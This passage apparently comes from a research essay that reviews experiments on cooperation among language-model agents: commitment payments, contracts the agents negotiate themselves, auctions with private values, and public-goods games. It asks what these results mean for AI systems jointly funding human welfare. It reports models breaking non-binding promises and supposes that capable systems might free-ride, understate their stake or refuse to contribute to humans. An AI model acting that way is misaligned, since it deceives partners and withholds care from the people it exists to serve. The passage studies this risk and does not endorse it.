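Paying for commitments helped in every setting but never produced the highest welfare. Promised payments counted as debts and brought the bank and the borrower closer to insolvency, so the two made few offers. In crowdfunding, the most projects launched with paid commitments, but hardly any sooner than with no mechanism, and the backers' money sat idle until launch. AI systems with no outside sponsor would face a similar limit. If a fund paid each of its 1,000 signers 1 unit, it would have to collect 6 units from each instead of 5, leaving their net cost unchanged.

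Ventures succeeded more often when participants committed funds early. When participants had committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, 82 percent of ventures succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they had committed 10 percent or less. Some of this gap may reflect differences between models, since models that commit early may also be less likely to withdraw.

The lesson applies only partly to caring for humans. A depositor who sees others commit to keeping their money in the bank has less reason to withdraw, because the bank is safer. A crowdfunding backer has to pledge to receive the project's reward. Each new commitment makes cooperation more attractive to the rest. An AI system asked to contribute to human welfare has the opposite incentive, because it can free-ride once enough others have committed to contributing.

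### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

In CoopEval, an agent could describe a contract with one number for each action. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave agents a harder bargaining problem. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square, but one has only red chips and the other only blue, apart from a few green ones for the start and finish. A player that finishes earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it earns nothing.

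Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without contracts, these promises weren't binding, and on average the models failed to keep 32 percent of them, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before they moved. In the most successful version, another language model turned the agreed terms into a short, program-like list of the squares each player would pay for, and the game made those payments automatically. Across six models and 80 boards, the players' combined reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

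Contracts in ordinary language did worse. A judge model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the contract covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with a program-like one and 46 percent with an ordinary-language one. Both types of contract covered only about 1.3 of the 2 squares each player needed. With the ordinary-language contract, players made fewer of the extra trades that would have filled the gap, and when they declined a trade they nearly always cited the contract. An incomplete agreement can therefore be worse than none. A fund for human welfare would have the same fault if it led systems to treat the matter as settled after raising 3,000 of the 5,000 units.

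On half of the boards, only one player could finish alone. Program-like contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68 percent on these boards and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for something in return but often settled for an even exchange of squares. When contracts transferred points instead, the terms were much less equal, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points.

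A system that expects others to fund human welfare is in the stronger player's position, because it does well without signing a contract. In the tests, agents in that position often signed anyway, and their contracts helped the partner who needed the deal. Counting on this in more capable systems would be risky. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger players may have failed to spot better bargains open to them, and a system that spots them will ask for more or refuse to sign.

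### Values that only one party knows

In all of these games the agents knew the payoffs. AI systems that fund human welfare would also have to learn how much the others have at stake, so tests with hidden values are closer to their task. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has a buyer and a seller bargain while each hides the worst price it would accept. Even the strongest agents missed some gains from trade. This may not reflect a lack of skill, because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary scheme with a balanced budget can always capture every gain in this situation.

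*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests whether agents tell the truth when honesty is their best strategy, as it is under the pivot mechanism. It compares how agents bid in two auctions, each with three bidders who have private values for an item. In the first, they submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In the second, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The two auctions should give the same result, but people bid more honestly in the second.

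Both tests involve private goods, and a bidder who bids too low may lose the item. In a large group, an agent that understates its stake in human welfare runs almost no such risk, so good results in an auction would be weak evidence that agents would report that stake honestly.

### What the experimenters supply

Most of these groups had between two and 15 members, though some studies, such as *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), look at far larger ones. A larger group doesn't by itself reproduce the problem of getting enough systems to sign a contract. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten agents in a game where each contributed unit returns 0.3 to every player, so four contributors come out ahead even if the other six give nothing. An agent could therefore be tempted to stay out of a contract and benefit from what the others contribute, but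 the game doesn't include contracts. A closer test would let any group of agents sign a contract without the rest and measure how many stayed out.

The experimenters also enforce the agreements. CoopEval transfers the agreed payments automatically, Fu and colleagues' simulation locks committed funds, and Wyse and colleagues' game gives a score of zero to a player that can't make a payment its contract requires. The agents therefore don't have to make their promises binding or prove to others that they are. Tewolde and colleagues leave games in which players read each other's programs to future work, though they cite Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner's 2025 evaluation of language models in such games.

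In these games, cooperation earns points for the players themselves, so the results don't show whether an AI system would give up anything for humans, which is the first thing a joint agreement needs. This gap is the hardest to close. Experimenters could tell 20 agents to value a third party's welfare at a set rate and watch how they divided the contributions. This would test how the agents bargain and whether they would abandon the third party to punish one agent that refused to contribute. But the experimenters would have supplied the concern for the third party, just as they now supply the selfish goal.
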